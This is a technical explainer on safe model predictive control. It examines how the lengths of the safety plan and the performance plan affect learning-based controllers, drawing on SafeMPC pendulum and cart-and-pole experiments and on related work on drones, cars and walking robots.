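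They tested this against an MPC controller that used a single plan, on 100 randomly generated problems with many unknown obstacles. With two plans, the drone reached its target 6.8% sooner on average, and its cumulative tracking error was 6.6% lower. They saw no collisions, but they proved safety only for a simplified linear model of the drone and stationary obstacles.

In Example 10 the constraint never changes, so planning as if it will relax only wastes time. SafeMPC lies between these cases, because more data can shrink its predicted sets and make new manoeuvres safe but cannot move the edge of the race track. An optimistic performance plan therefore makes more sense when the obstacle is the controller's own uncertainty than when it is a fixed constraint.

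Even with two plans, a controller can get stuck behind an obstacle if every safe move takes it farther from the target. Saccani and Fagiano had to add a separate rule that gives the drone a temporary target to one side. Soloperto, Mesbah and Allgöwer (2022), in *Safe Exploration and Escape Local Minima with Model Predictive Control*, instead build the solution into the planning problem. Their learning plan explores unknown areas only if doing so might improve performance, and their backup plan stays in known space. They prove that the method converges and show that it can escape such traps.

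### What planning twice costs

For a system with one motor, such as the cart and pole, the joint problem has T + H − r free inputs, or 18 when T = 4, H = 15 and r = 1. The controller must predict the outcome of both plans each time the solver adjusts them, and Koller and colleagues found that computing the GP's uncertainty along the plans takes most of the time. Each of the four state variables has its own GP, so one pass through both plans takes up to 76 GP predictions.

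The time needed to compute each standard deviation grows roughly with the square of the number of data points. To limit it, Koller and colleagues gave the GP at most 150 points, choosing the most informative when they had more. They expected that a carefully optimised version could run in real time.

A second plan can add little solving time if the planning problem is convex, as it is for Saccani and Fagiano's drone, which has a linear model. Adding the second plan nearly doubled the number of inputs to optimise but raised the solving time by only 12.6%, to about 40 milliseconds per step. Finding the free area around the drone took longer, at about 60 milliseconds. SafeMPC's problem is non-convex, so a second plan could raise its solving time by much more.

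Another option is to do the computationally heavy planning in advance. *VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-plan controller with a long horizon as a teacher for a race car that sees the track through a camera. The teacher runs in simulation, where it knows the whole track. A second controller, the student, has a short horizon and learns to imitate the teacher by adjusting its own cost function. The student came close to the teacher's lap times on new tracks and needed over 90% less computation per step. However, it no longer has to find a separate safe plan at each step. It learns to stay within its field of view by imitation, which is weaker than the teacher's guarantee.

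### Switching to the safety plan

When the solver fails, SafeMPC stops pursuing the task and follows the stored safety plan. The cost function does not include that plan, so the optimization does not favor a gentle return over an abrupt one. A race car may brake hard after a single failed search, find a new plan a moment later, and then have to regain its speed. Koller and colleagues suspected that frequent switching harmed performance in some of their experiments, and left a remedy to future work.

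A larger r would delay the switch to a path chosen only for safety. With r = 3, the second and third inputs of the stored plan also belong to the performance plan, so the controller could fail to find a solution twice in a row and still follow the path it had planned for the task. With r = 1, it switches at the first failure.

The planner can also give some weight to the quality of the backup plan. Soloperto and colleagues give it a small weight in the cost function, enough to favour a backup that ends nearer the target without letting it dominate the learning plan. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using a backup that continues the mission. Its controller generates pairs of plans, each with an exploratory part and a backup, and rejects any pair that is unsafe or would exceed a limit on exploration cost.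 If no pair passes, the vehicle continues its task without exploring, following the safe plan it had already chosen.

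## What did experiments with a short and a long horizon show?

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC only in simulation, on two systems. In the pendulum experiments, the agent only had to learn as much as it could about the dynamics without letting the pendulum fall. In the cart-and-pole experiments, it had to drive a cart to a target while keeping a pole upright. The pendulum results mainly show the effect of changing T. The cart-and-pole results also show the effect of changing H, and include a comparison with a planner that has no safety trajectory.

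### The pendulum and its safe set

The pendulum was half a metre long and weighed 0.15 kilograms, and its motor could apply a torque between −1 and 1. Koller and colleagues say that this limit makes the pendulum fall once it tilts beyond a certain angle. But with the printed values, the torque from gravity never exceeds 0.74 newton metres, so a motor torque of 1 could push the pendulum back up from any angle. The simulation probably used a smaller limit or a rescaled torque.

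The backup controller was a *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard feedback rule that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. Koller and colleagues wrote in their 2018 SafeMPC paper that they derived it from h, the approximate model that the agent starts with. In their 2019 SafeMPC paper, they said they based it on the true system, although the experiment otherwise looks the same.

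Both papers place the safe set inside the *true* region of attraction, the states from which the backup controller brings the pendulum upright. An engineer with an unfamiliar machine would have to estimate this region, and would probably get a smaller or less reliable safe set.

### How to score exploration

Koller and colleagues scored each run by the *mutual information* between the agent's samples and the unknown function g, which measures how much the samples reduce the uncertainty about g. For a GP with one output and noise level λ, it is

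½ ln det(I + K/λ²)

where K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of samples. Suppose the GP's initial standard deviation is ten times the noise level. One measurement is then worth ½ ln(101), or 2.31. Repeating it at the same state and input adds only 0.34, while a measurement far away, where g is unrelated, adds another 2.31.

The formula depends on where the agent took its samples, not on what it measured there, so a high score means that the agent visited many different states and inputs. It does not directly show that the agent could control the pendulum better afterwards.

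### Exploring the pendulum with resets

In the first experiment, Koller and colleagues let the agent place the pendulum in any state before each measurement. The agent looked for the state and input where the GP's predictions were most uncertain, but it could only choose a pair that began a T-step plan back to the safe set. This search is non-convex, so they repeated it from 25 random starting points each time. They ran the experiment for every T from 1 to 5.

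At T = 1 the agent could go only one step outside the safe set. Its samples clustered around the upright position, and the information it gained soon levelled off. At T = 4 it explored a much larger region and had gathered the most information after 200 measurements. At T = 5 it was too cautious at first, because the predicted set at the end of the plan was too large.

The longer horizons gained less information than the shorter ones at first but overtook them later. The experiment stopped at 300 measurements. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Berkenkamp (2019) expects that the longest horizon would eventually do best with more measurements.

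The pendulum could be placed anywhere for the next measurement, so the agent never had to carry out its return plans. The experiment therefore shows how much exploration the safety check allows at each T, but not whether the plans would have worked.

### Why the best safety horizon lengthens with more data

A longer plan gives the pendulum more time to return, but the predicted set also grows for longer. As the model improves, this growth matters less and the extra time becomes more valuable.

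The earlier one-dimensional example, with a slope of 1.1 and no feedback, shows the change. Its radius follows r₊ = 1.2r + 0.1r² + βσ, and its safe set has a half-width of 0.12. Suppose also that the input can move the state by at most 0.06 per step. The table gives the greatest distance from the centre at which the agent can start and still have a valid return plan:

| βσ | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 6 |
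|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.127 | 0.130 | no plan | no plan |
| 0.02 | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.198 | no plan |
| 0.01 | 0.155 | 0.185 | 0.235 | 0.272 |

Each time βσ halves, the best T rises by two steps. At T = 1, dividing βσ by four barely helps, because the input can move the state only a limited distance in one step. The pendulum's information gain at T = 1 probably levelled off for the same reason.

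Exploration makes long plans even harder, because the agent deliberately picks a first step with a large error. In the example, the first error can be as large as 0.12 when T = 1. When T = 5, that error grows by a factor of 1.2 at each of the four later steps, so it can't start above about 0.058, even if those steps add no error. The agent must then avoid the most uncertain states and inputs, which are the ones it would learn most from.

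Berkenkamp suggests starting with a short T and lengthening it once the model is accurate enough, or once the information gained at the current T levels off. Alternatively, the controller could choose any length up to a maximum. With T fixed at 5, a plan that returns to the safe set after four steps fails the check if its fifth set doesn't fit inside the safe set. A controller that could stop at four steps could use that plan.

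The benefit of a longer T also depends on the model continuing to improve. The GP was limited to 150 data points, although the agent had collected 325 by the end of the first experiment, including the 25 it started with. This limit restricted how far the uncertainty could shrink.

Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) offer a way around this limit in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*. The computation time for an exact GP grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as many points take about a thousand times as long. Their method approximates the kernel with a fixed number of sine and cosine waves, so the main matrix in the calculation stays the same size however much data the agent collects.

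Leaving out some waves adds an error, so their confidence band has an extra term:

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ |g(z) − Pg(z)| + βσ(z)

Here z is a state paired with an input, and Pg is the part of g that the chosen waves can represent. With high probability, the bound holds for every z at once, as a SafeMPC-style guarantee requires. Jagdt and colleagues report that a safe MPC controller with this model explored about as well as one with a full GP and needed less computation when there were many data points.

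The number of waves may become a problem for larger systems. If the designer keeps every frequency within five grid spacings of zero, the pendulum, which has three variables including its torque, would need roughly 500 waves. The cart and pole, which have five variables including the motor's input, would need roughly 16,000.

### Exploring without resets

In their next experiment, Koller and colleagues started the pendulum in the safe set and ran it for 200 steps without resetting it, updating the GP after every step. One version of the agent had only a safety plan and chose the input with the most uncertain immediate outcome. The other also had a five-step performance plan, which maximised the total uncertainty over those steps. The shared first input and the distance penalty described earlier linked the two plans.

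T = 4 again gave the best results, and T = 5 did slightly worse. After 50 steps, the agent had gathered similar amounts of information with T = 3 and T = 4. By 200 steps, it had gathered much more with T = 4, while the amount with T = 3 had grown only modestly since step 50. This fits the experiment with resets, where a longer T helped only after the agent had collected some data.

Adding the performance plan increased the information gathered at every T except 1. Koller and colleagues call the improvement drastic and attribute it to the extra freedom the second plan gives the agent. At T = 1, the first input must bring the pendulum straight back to the safe set, so even a good long-term plan has little influence on what the agent can do next.

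However, the comparison changes both the number of plans and the number of moves whose uncertainty the agent considers. The agent with one plan considered only its next move, while the agent with two plans considered five. A single-plan agent that added up the uncertainty along its plan might have gained some of the same benefit. At T = 5, both plans were five steps long and the second one still helped, so the improvement there did not come from making H longer than T.

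The value of H is also uncertain. Both papers say that H was fixed at 5, but the corresponding plot in Berkenkamp's thesis labels its horizontal axis "T = H". If the label is correct, the two plans were always the same length, so the experiment does not show what a long performance plan adds to a short safety plan. The result at T = 1 would also have a simpler explanation, because the performance plan would have been only one step long.

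Neither paper states how many times Koller and colleagues repeated the pendulum experiments. The small difference between T = 4 and T = 5 could therefore depend on the particular run.

### Driving the cart to its target

The cart-and-pole experiments tested whether the agent could complete a task. The cart started at position −2 and had to reach 2.6 on a rail that ended at 3.0, so it had little room to overshoot. The pole started upright and had to stay within 90 degrees of vertical. The cart and the pole each weighed half a kilogram, and the motor's input was limited to the range −5 to 5. The backup controller was again a linear quadratic regulator based on the true system.

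The agent began with no data. It made eight attempts, or *episodes*, of 50 steps each, and updated its model after each episode. Koller and colleagues repeated every experiment six times and reported averages.

The first experiment compared agents with and without a performance plan, for each T from 1 to 4. With a performance plan (H = 15), the agent learned to move towards the target. Without one, it minimised the squared distance to the target over the steps of its safety plan and failed to find any reasonable strategy.

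The mechanics of the cart and pole probably explain much of this failure. To travel right without dropping the pole, the cart must first move slightly left so that the pole leans right. The first few steps of a good plan therefore take the cart away from its target. An agent with a horizon of at most four steps may account for this movement away from the target but not the later progress towards it, so it stays where it is.

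A second test varied H while keeping T at 2:

| H | SafeMPC: failed episodes | SafeMPC: final cost | No safety plan: failed episodes | No safety plan: final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | above 1,000 | 87.5% | 282 |
| 10 | 0% | 661 | 10.4% | 164 |
| 15 | 0% | 163 | 18.7% | 153 |

The failure rates cover all eight episodes. The costs come from the last episode of each repetition and leave out any that failed.

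The SafeMPC columns are the clearest evidence that a short safety horizon works well with a long performance horizon. The safety plan was two steps long in every row, so the fall in cost came from lengthening the performance plan. Most of the improvement came between H = 10 and H = 15, which suggests that the agent needed to plan more than ten steps ahead to find a good way of moving the cart. Koller and colleagues did not test larger values of H, so a longer plan might have lowered the cost further.

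### What the costs mean

The paper defines the cost of an episode as 0.1 times the squared distance to the target, summed over steps 0 to 50. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the reported figures leave out the factor of 0.1.

A cart that never moved would stay 4.6 units from its target. The squared distance is 21.16, which adds up to about 1,079 over 51 time points, or about 108 after multiplying by the factor of 0.1. The reported costs make sense if they leave out this factor. If they included it, every controller in the table would have done worse than a cart standing still, including the ones that Koller and colleagues describe as successful.

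On this reading, a cost above 1,000 means that the cart hardly moved or did something equally bad. A cart moving at a steady speed would have a cost of about 163 if it reached the target after 22 steps and stayed there. With a cost of 661, it would have covered slightly less than half the distance by the end of the episode. These comparisons are rough because an average over six repetitions can combine good runs with bad ones.

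The calculation also makes the zero failure rate at H = 5 much weaker evidence than the zero failure rate at H = 15. A cart that barely moves is unlikely to run off the rail or drop its pole, whereas at H = 15 the agent stayed safe while doing the task.

### Removing the safety plan

The table's last two columns show results for *cautious MPC*, a controller that had only the performance plan. It limited the predicted probability of violating the constraints, using an approximate forecast of the cart's motion. Its plan did not have to end in a safe set, and the controller kept no earlier plan to fall back on.

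Each failure rate is based on 48 attempts, from six repetitions of eight episodes. Cautious MPC failed in 42 of them at H = 5, 5 at H = 10 and 9 at H = 15. Koller and colleagues suggest different causes for the failures at short and long horizons.

At H = 5, the controller planned too few steps ahead to account for the safety consequences of its actions. A plan could keep the pole within its limits for five steps and still leave it falling too fast to recover by the time the controller replanned.

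At H = 15 the controller was more likely to detect such a danger, but it had trouble finding a plan that satisfied the constraints over all 15 steps. Without SafeMPC's stored plan, a failed search could lead to a crash.

H = 10 had the fewest failures, probably because it was a compromise between these problems. About one attempt in ten still failed, and none of the three lengths that Koller and colleagues tried was safe.

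At H = 15, SafeMPC's safety appears to worsen performance only slightly, with an average cost of 163 compared with 153 for cautious MPC. But cautious MPC's average leaves out its failed attempts. If 18.7% of cautious MPC's final attempts failed and each were given a cost above about 208, SafeMPC would have the lower average. Someone running a real cart would probably give a crash a much higher cost than that, since standing still has a cost of 1,079.

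The average of 282 at H = 5 is especially unreliable. Only 6 of the 48 attempts succeeded, and some of those may not have been final episodes, so the average may come from one or two runs.

SafeMPC's lack of failures in 48 attempts at H = 15 also leaves some uncertainty. If the attempts were independent, this result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The attempts were not fully independent, because all eight in a repetition used the same growing data set. The theorem does not guarantee the result either, since Koller and colleagues again fixed β at 2.

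It is also unclear which part of SafeMPC prevented the crashes. It had larger predicted sets than cautious MPC, as well as a terminal constraint, a stored plan and a backup controller designed from the true system. If the lack of a fallback caused many of the failures at H = 15, giving cautious MPC the same backup controller might have prevented some of them without worst-case ellipsoids. Koller and colleagues did not test this combination.

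### Unsteady learning with longer safety plans

With H fixed at 15, the agents with T = 1 and T = 2 improved fairly steadily over the eight episodes. The costs for T = 3 and T = 4 fluctuated more. A longer safety plan therefore did not clearly help here, although it had in the pendulum experiments.

Koller and colleagues tentatively blame more frequent switching to the stored safety plan. A longer safety plan allows more aggressive manoeuvres, and the cart then has to recover from them.

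If this is right, T = 3 and T = 4 should have led to more switches to the stored plan, mostly after aggressive manoeuvres. The paper does not report how often the controller switched. The solver could also have failed more often, causing switches even when the cart was moving gently, because a larger T lets the predicted sets grow for longer and gives the solver more inputs to choose.

Some of the fluctuation may be due to chance. If five repetitions had a cost of 163 and the cart never left its starting position in the sixth, the average cost would be 316. One bad run out of six could therefore make an episode's average cost almost twice that of the previous episode.

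## How short can the safety horizon be?

A safety plan has to be long enough to reach the safe set. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds to stop, or 40 steps of a tenth of a second. If the car is stationary in every state in the safe set, the plan needs at least 40 steps.

With T = 10, the plan lasts one second and can reduce the speed by at most 5 m/s, so the car may drive at no more than 5 m/s. To hold a steady speed, it has to drive slightly slower still. The first input keeps the speed constant, which leaves only nine steps for braking:

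| T | Highest speed from which the car can stop | Highest speed it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 m/s | 4.5 m/s |
| 20 | 10 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
| 40 | 20 m/s | 19.5 m/s |
| 41 | 20.5 m/s | 20 m/s |

These numbers are for a controller that knows exactly how well the brakes work. If the braking deceleration could be anywhere between 4 and 6 metres per second squared, the controller has to plan for 4, and stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 steps. Uncertainty therefore raises the lower limit on T, and the growth of the predicted sets reduces the upper limit.

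### Leaving out the terminal constraint

Without the terminal constraint that the car must stop by the end of the plan, a short T makes the car unsafe instead of slow. Suppose the controller only checks that the car will not hit anything in the next ten steps, or one second. The car can now drive at 20 m/s. It travels 17.5 metres in the first second of full braking, so the controller can find a ten-step plan that avoids a parked lorry until the gap falls to 17.5 metres. A controller that earns reward for speed may not brake until about that point. Stopping takes 40 metres, so the car would then hit the lorry at about 15 m/s.

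*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2024) shows the same failure in a simulated emergency-braking task. An MPC controller planned five steps ahead with no terminal constraint. It drove on for the first few steps. By the fourth, it was braking as hard as it could, but a violation was already unavoidable. The problem disappeared with a long enough constraint horizon.

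Yang and colleagues call a state *initially feasible* if some plan passes the controller's checks now. It is *endlessly feasible* if such a plan will also exist at every later step, whichever valid plans the controller follows until then. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the lorry, the car is initially feasible for T = 10 but not endlessly feasible. Yang and colleagues prove that, without a terminal constraint, checking fewer future steps can only enlarge the set of initially feasible states and shrink the set of endlessly feasible ones.

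*Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out that designers still often leave the constraint out when a safe set is hard to construct during operation, and that MPC usually works well without it. It argues that if a robot knows only the surroundings it has sensed so far, nobody can certify its safety forever without strong assumptions about the rest. Certifying a robot that can always stop inside the area it has scanned, like Saccani and Fagiano's drone, requires fewer assumptions, but something could still run into the robot.

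### How a larger safe set shortens the plan

The car needs a shorter plan if the backup controller can take over while it is still moving. From 20 m/s, the required number of steps falls as follows:

| Highest speed in the safe set | Steps needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 40 |
| 5 m/s | 30 |
| 10 m/s | 20 |
| 15 m/s | 10 |

The largest safe set contains every state from which *some* controller could satisfy the constraints forever. For the car approaching the lorry, these are the states in which the stopping distance, v²/10 metres at a speed of v, is no greater than the gap. With this set, T = 1 is enough. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 43 metres from the lorry, it may hold its speed for another step, because that leaves 41 metres. It may not do so again, because only 39 would remain.

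Yang and colleagues show that this works in general for a system with known, deterministic dynamics. If the controller checks the present state and requires the next one to lie in the largest safe set, it always has a valid action.

That set is hard to find. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* can compute it by identifying the states from which a violation is unavoidable, but the computation becomes impractical for systems with many state variables. Neural networks can approximate the set for larger systems, though often without a guarantee. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a set from this kind of analysis as the terminal constraint of an MPC controller, so the system can stay safe after the plan ends even if the plan is much shorter than the task.

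*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) uses a probabilistic safety condition to get long-term safety from short plans. In its driving simulations, only this method reached the desired safety level with plans short enough to compute in real time. The quantitative comparison left out cases where every method had less than a 30% chance of staying safe.

In SafeMPC, a larger safe set also allows longer plans, because the last predicted set has more room to fit inside it. In the earlier one-dimensional example without feedback, doubling the safe set's half-width from 0.12 to 0.24 would allow plans of up to six steps instead of four. But the backup controller would have to work from every state in the larger set on the real system, whose dynamics are partly unknown. Without a larger safe set, the useful range of T can be narrow, as in the pendulum experiments,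 where T = 5 did worse than T = 4.

### How soon does an unavoidable violation happen?

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the lorry, has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state *irrecoverable*. The state itself violates no constraint, but every sequence of actions from it eventually leads to a violation.

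They assume that there is a number H* such that a violation always follows within H* steps of entering an irrecoverable state. (H* concerns safety, not the performance horizon H.) If the car's top speed is 20 m/s, H* is 40, because after 40 steps of full braking the car has either stopped or crashed. With a perfect model, a planner that looks at least H* steps ahead can recognise and avoid every irrecoverable state without a safe set.

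H* can be large. A drone might have too little charge to reach any landing site but enough to fly for another 20 minutes. With steps of a tenth of a second, H* would then be at least 12,000. The assumption rules out only systems in which the delay has no upper limit.

Thomas and colleagues use H* to set a penalty. In their modified task, an agent that breaks a constraint stays in the unsafe state forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. Normal rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state can earn at most r_max for H* steps before the penalty begins, which gives a total of at most

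(r_max·(1 − γ^H*) − C·γ^H*) / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the agent able to stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

The longer the delay before a violation, the more the discount factor reduces the penalty's present value, and the larger C has to be. With rewards between 0 and 1, the smallest sufficient penalties per step are roughly:

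| H* | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 67 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 1.7 |

For the drone with the low battery, C would have to exceed 10⁵² even at γ = 0.99, which is too large for any learning algorithm to use. So in practice, the method works only when violations follow fairly soon after the mistakes that cause them.

Thomas and colleagues prove a similar result for a learned model that predicts a set of next states always containing the true one. The agent values each action by its worst predicted outcome. If some action is still worth at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest value is safe. Far from the data, the predicted sets may be so large that no action meets this condition, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee safety.

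Their practical algorithm lost this protection because it averaged over an ensemble of models instead of using the worst case, which appeared too conservative and harmed exploration. It trained on imagined trajectories of 10 steps, which worked slightly better than 5. On four simulated robots, it matched or exceeded the rewards of several model-free methods with a fraction of their safety violations. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers methods from 2021 and earlier, and newer methods can use much longer imagined trajectories. The definition of H* remains useful because it separates the time needed to detect danger from the time needed to complete a task.

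### A safety critic for the next half-second

A walking robot can fall several steps after it stumbles, but it is hard to specify which states make the fall unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes neural networks that learn to predict such failures. Its *safety critic* estimates the probability that a simulated four-legged robot will avoid failure for the next T steps.

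The training data come from the robot's own attempts to walk in simulation, under random disturbances. Ju and colleagues label each time step "safe" if no failure followed within T steps and "unsafe" otherwise, and train the critic to predict the label. An unsafe example counts for less if the failure came later. An example 25 steps before a failure has about 28% of the weight of one immediately before it. Failures become rare as the robot improves, so the researchers store unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them.

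Two more training terms make the critic's output change smoothly with the state and discourage sudden drops along safe trajectories. Five networks make separate predictions, and the combined estimate gives most weight to the pessimistic ones. If an action would reduce the predicted safety too much, a filter corrects it slightly. The robot also trains with the filter on and learns to propose actions that need less correction.

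Ju and colleagues compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps on flat and uneven ground, with either noisy actions or sudden pushes. They trained each version five times. With the shortest horizon, the success rate tended to fall under stronger disturbances, probably because the critic detected danger too late. The 25-step horizon, equal to half a second, was the most consistent, with the best or nearly the best success rate over a wide range of conditions. At 50 steps, the filter could become too cautious, which reduced the reward and, in some conditions, the success rate.

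Ju and colleagues plot these success rates as curves without giving the numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Their list of training settings also gives a horizon of 5 steps, not 25, and it is unclear which value they used when comparing their method with others.

They do report how early the critic warned of a failure under pushes, which was on average 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground. A critic based on an earlier method, SafeFall, warned 12 and 17 steps ahead. The reported accuracy was only 62% on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground, similar to SafeFall's. These accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the error rates in the same table. On flat ground, the critic mistook 8% of unsafe episodes for safe and 7% of safe episodes for unsafe, which should give an accuracy above 90%.

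A longer horizon enlarges the set of states that SafeMPC computes, but here it makes the critic's task harder, because whether the robot falls a second from now depends on many actions and disturbances before then. Ju and colleagues suggest that critics with longer horizons overfit their training conditions and become too pessimistic in new ones.

The method offers no formal guarantee. A "safe" label means only that the robot avoided failure for T steps, and it may have been unable to continue safely after that. A state labeled "unsafe" may still have been recoverable, since a better policy might have saved the robot. The filter also allows larger violations of its safety condition when the five networks disagree more. In SafeMPC, by contrast, greater uncertainty enlarges the predicted sets and makes the safety check stricter.

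### Chattering near a constraint

Even when T is long enough for safety, a filter can make a system oscillate, which engineers call *chattering*. Suppose a controller keeps steering a drone towards a boundary. The filter does nothing until the next input would be unsafe, then pushes the drone back. The controller steers towards the boundary again, and the cycle repeats. The rapid changes of input may also make the model less accurate than the filter is designed for, which could cause a violation.

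Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, reduced chattering without lengthening the safety plan. A standard filter minimises only the correction to the next input. Theirs predicts what the controller will propose over the next M steps and minimises the weighted sum

‖π₀ − u₀‖² + 0.85·‖π₁ − u₁‖² + … + 0.85^(M−1)·‖π_{M−1} − u_{M−1}‖²

where π_j is the proposed input at step j and u_j is the safe input that the filter plans to use instead. A larger M makes the filter act earlier and more gently.

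They tested it on a small Crazyflie drone whose controller tried to follow a path that extended beyond the permitted area. T was 10 throughout, and they flew each version five times:

| Filter | Rate of change of the inputs | Largest correction | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 30.3 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| M = 2 | 23.2 | 0.45 m | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.7 | 0.42 m | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.2 | 0.30 m | 194 |

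With M = 10, the oscillation near the boundary shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The filter intervened more than twice as often, but its corrections to the drone were smaller and smoother. In cart-and-pole simulations with T = 20, increasing M from 1 to 10 raised the solving time by about 60%.

Changing M doesn't affect the safety proof, because M changes only what the filter minimises, not the constraints. The proof shows recursive feasibility if the model error stays within a known limit and a backup controller keeps the system inside the terminal set. In the experiments, however, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the limit to the largest error they had observed, which a later error could exceed.

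The method has to query the controller about future inputs, so it does not suit a human pilot. Where it applies, chattering alone is not a reason to increase T. In the drone experiment, considering future corrections removed most of the oscillation without lengthening the safety plan.

### Changing the horizon during operation

A fixed T must be long enough for the most demanding situation, but a car needs 40 steps to stop only when it is going fast. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) reviews controllers that adjust their horizon according to speed, tracking error or the distance to obstacles. One simple rule uses a short horizon above a certain speed and a long one below it. This may suit path following, but a safety plan that must end with the car stationary needs the longer horizon at high speed. Alternatively, a controller can keep the number of steps fixed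 and make the later ones longer, which extends the plan in time without adding inputs. For safety, it would then also have to check what happens between steps.

The controller can also learn when to look further ahead. Bøhn, Gros and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control*, trained an agent to choose the horizon from the current state. After only minutes of learning, the agent clearly improved on a fixed horizon in two control tasks. But it could choose too short a T in a state it has rarely seen, so a safety plan would still need a check that does not depend on the agent.

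*Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control* (Mümken, Schwung and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum horizon based on predicted conflicts. Each drone extends its neighbours' recent flight paths in straight lines and looks for possible conflicts. It then uses the shortest plan, from 4 to 10 steps, that reaches the latest predicted conflict. The same plan covers both safety and performance, so the two horizons are equal (T = H).

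In 120 simulated runs, the drones always kept their required separation, with an average horizon of 4.1 to 4.5 steps. Solving each step was 4.5 to 8.6 times faster than with a fixed horizon of 10. But with a fixed horizon of 4, the drones failed to maintain separation.

This failure casts doubt on the guarantee. According to Mümken and colleagues, a wrong conflict prediction can reduce efficiency but never safety, because a horizon of 4 steps is above the minimum of 3 given by their formula. A controller that always uses 4 steps is also above that minimum. The proof assumes that a valid plan exists at every step whenever the horizon is at least the minimum. The plans rely on predictions of how neighbours will move, and the neighbours may move differently.

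The minimum also does not depend on the drones' speed. At their top speed of 3 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², they need 10 steps (one second) to stop. A four-step plan can reduce their speed by only 1.2 m/s. Each drone keeps a safety zone that widens with its speed, but with the settings in these tests, the extra width covers only a quarter of its braking distance. The good results therefore probably depended on the drones predicting conflicts early enough, as well as on the minimum horizon.

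SafeMPC could change T more easily, because its fallback proof only requires a stored plan of any length that ends in the safe set. The confidence scaling β would have to be large enough for the longest plan. In the car example, the controller would have to lengthen T before the car sped up. A car holding 4.5 m/s with T = 10 needs an 11-step plan before it can accelerate to 5 m/s, with one step to speed up and ten to stop. If the predicted set at the end of that plan is too large, the search fails, and the car can continue at 4.5 m/s with the shorter plan.

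## Can tighter uncertainty sets allow a longer safety horizon?

In the SafeMPC pendulum experiments, even a five-step safety plan was too long, because the last predicted set was too large. Some of that size reflected real uncertainty about the pendulum, and the rest came from how SafeMPC calculates the set. In *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024) criticise the calculation for assuming the worst model error afresh at every step, although the unknown function g does not change during the plan. They also criticise its use of smoothness constants that must hold over the whole operating region.

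### A fixed error treated as a new one

For example, a cart's motor may be up to 10% stronger or weaker than modeled. An input u moves the cart by (1 + θ)u, where θ is an unknown constant between −0.1 and 0.1. The plan is to drive one unit out and back, so the inputs are 1 and −1.

After the first step, the cart is between 0.9 and 1.1. A motor that is 10% too strong carries it too far on the way out and too far by the same amount on the way back, so it returns exactly where it started. The same is true for every other θ, so the reachable set after two steps is a single point.

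SafeMPC's first interval has a radius of 0.1. The second step adds another 0.1, which allows for a motor that is too strong on the way out and too weak on the way back. It also adds L_g times the first radius. L_g must be at least 0.1 because the error g changes by up to 0.1 per unit of input. Even at that minimum, the term adds 0.01, although the error does not depend on the cart's position. The final radius is then 0.21, so with a safe set of half-width 0.2, the controller would reject a plan that returns the cart exactly to where it started.

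| Inputs | True radius after two steps | SafeMPC's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then −1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 1, then −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 1, then 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

If the cart keeps going in the same direction, the errors of a fixed motor do add up, and SafeMPC's set is almost exact. The set is loosest for plans that go out and return, as safety plans often must.

### Drawing whole functions

As a remedy, Prajapat and colleagues propose drawing complete functions from the GP, simulating the system with each one, and looking for a single input sequence that is safe in every simulation. In the cart example, each draw corresponds to one value of θ, and every simulated cart returns to its start.

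A function has infinitely many values, so the method draws them only where it needs them. The solver starts from a guess of the inputs and of each simulated path, and the method draws the values of g at all the steps of a path together. It adds these values to that simulation's data as if they were measurements and updates the GP. The solver's next iteration then moves the paths slightly. If the solver returns to an earlier state and input, the updated GP gives the same value again (up to a tiny noise term), and neighbouring points get similar values. Once the solver has settled on a plan, each simulated path therefore follows a single function. The method also draws the slopes of g, which the solver needs, and discards any function that leaves the GP's confidence band.

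The controller minimises the average cost over the simulations, so one plan serves both safety and performance, and T = H. This makes a long T more valuable than in SafeMPC, which uses a separate plan to minimise the cost.

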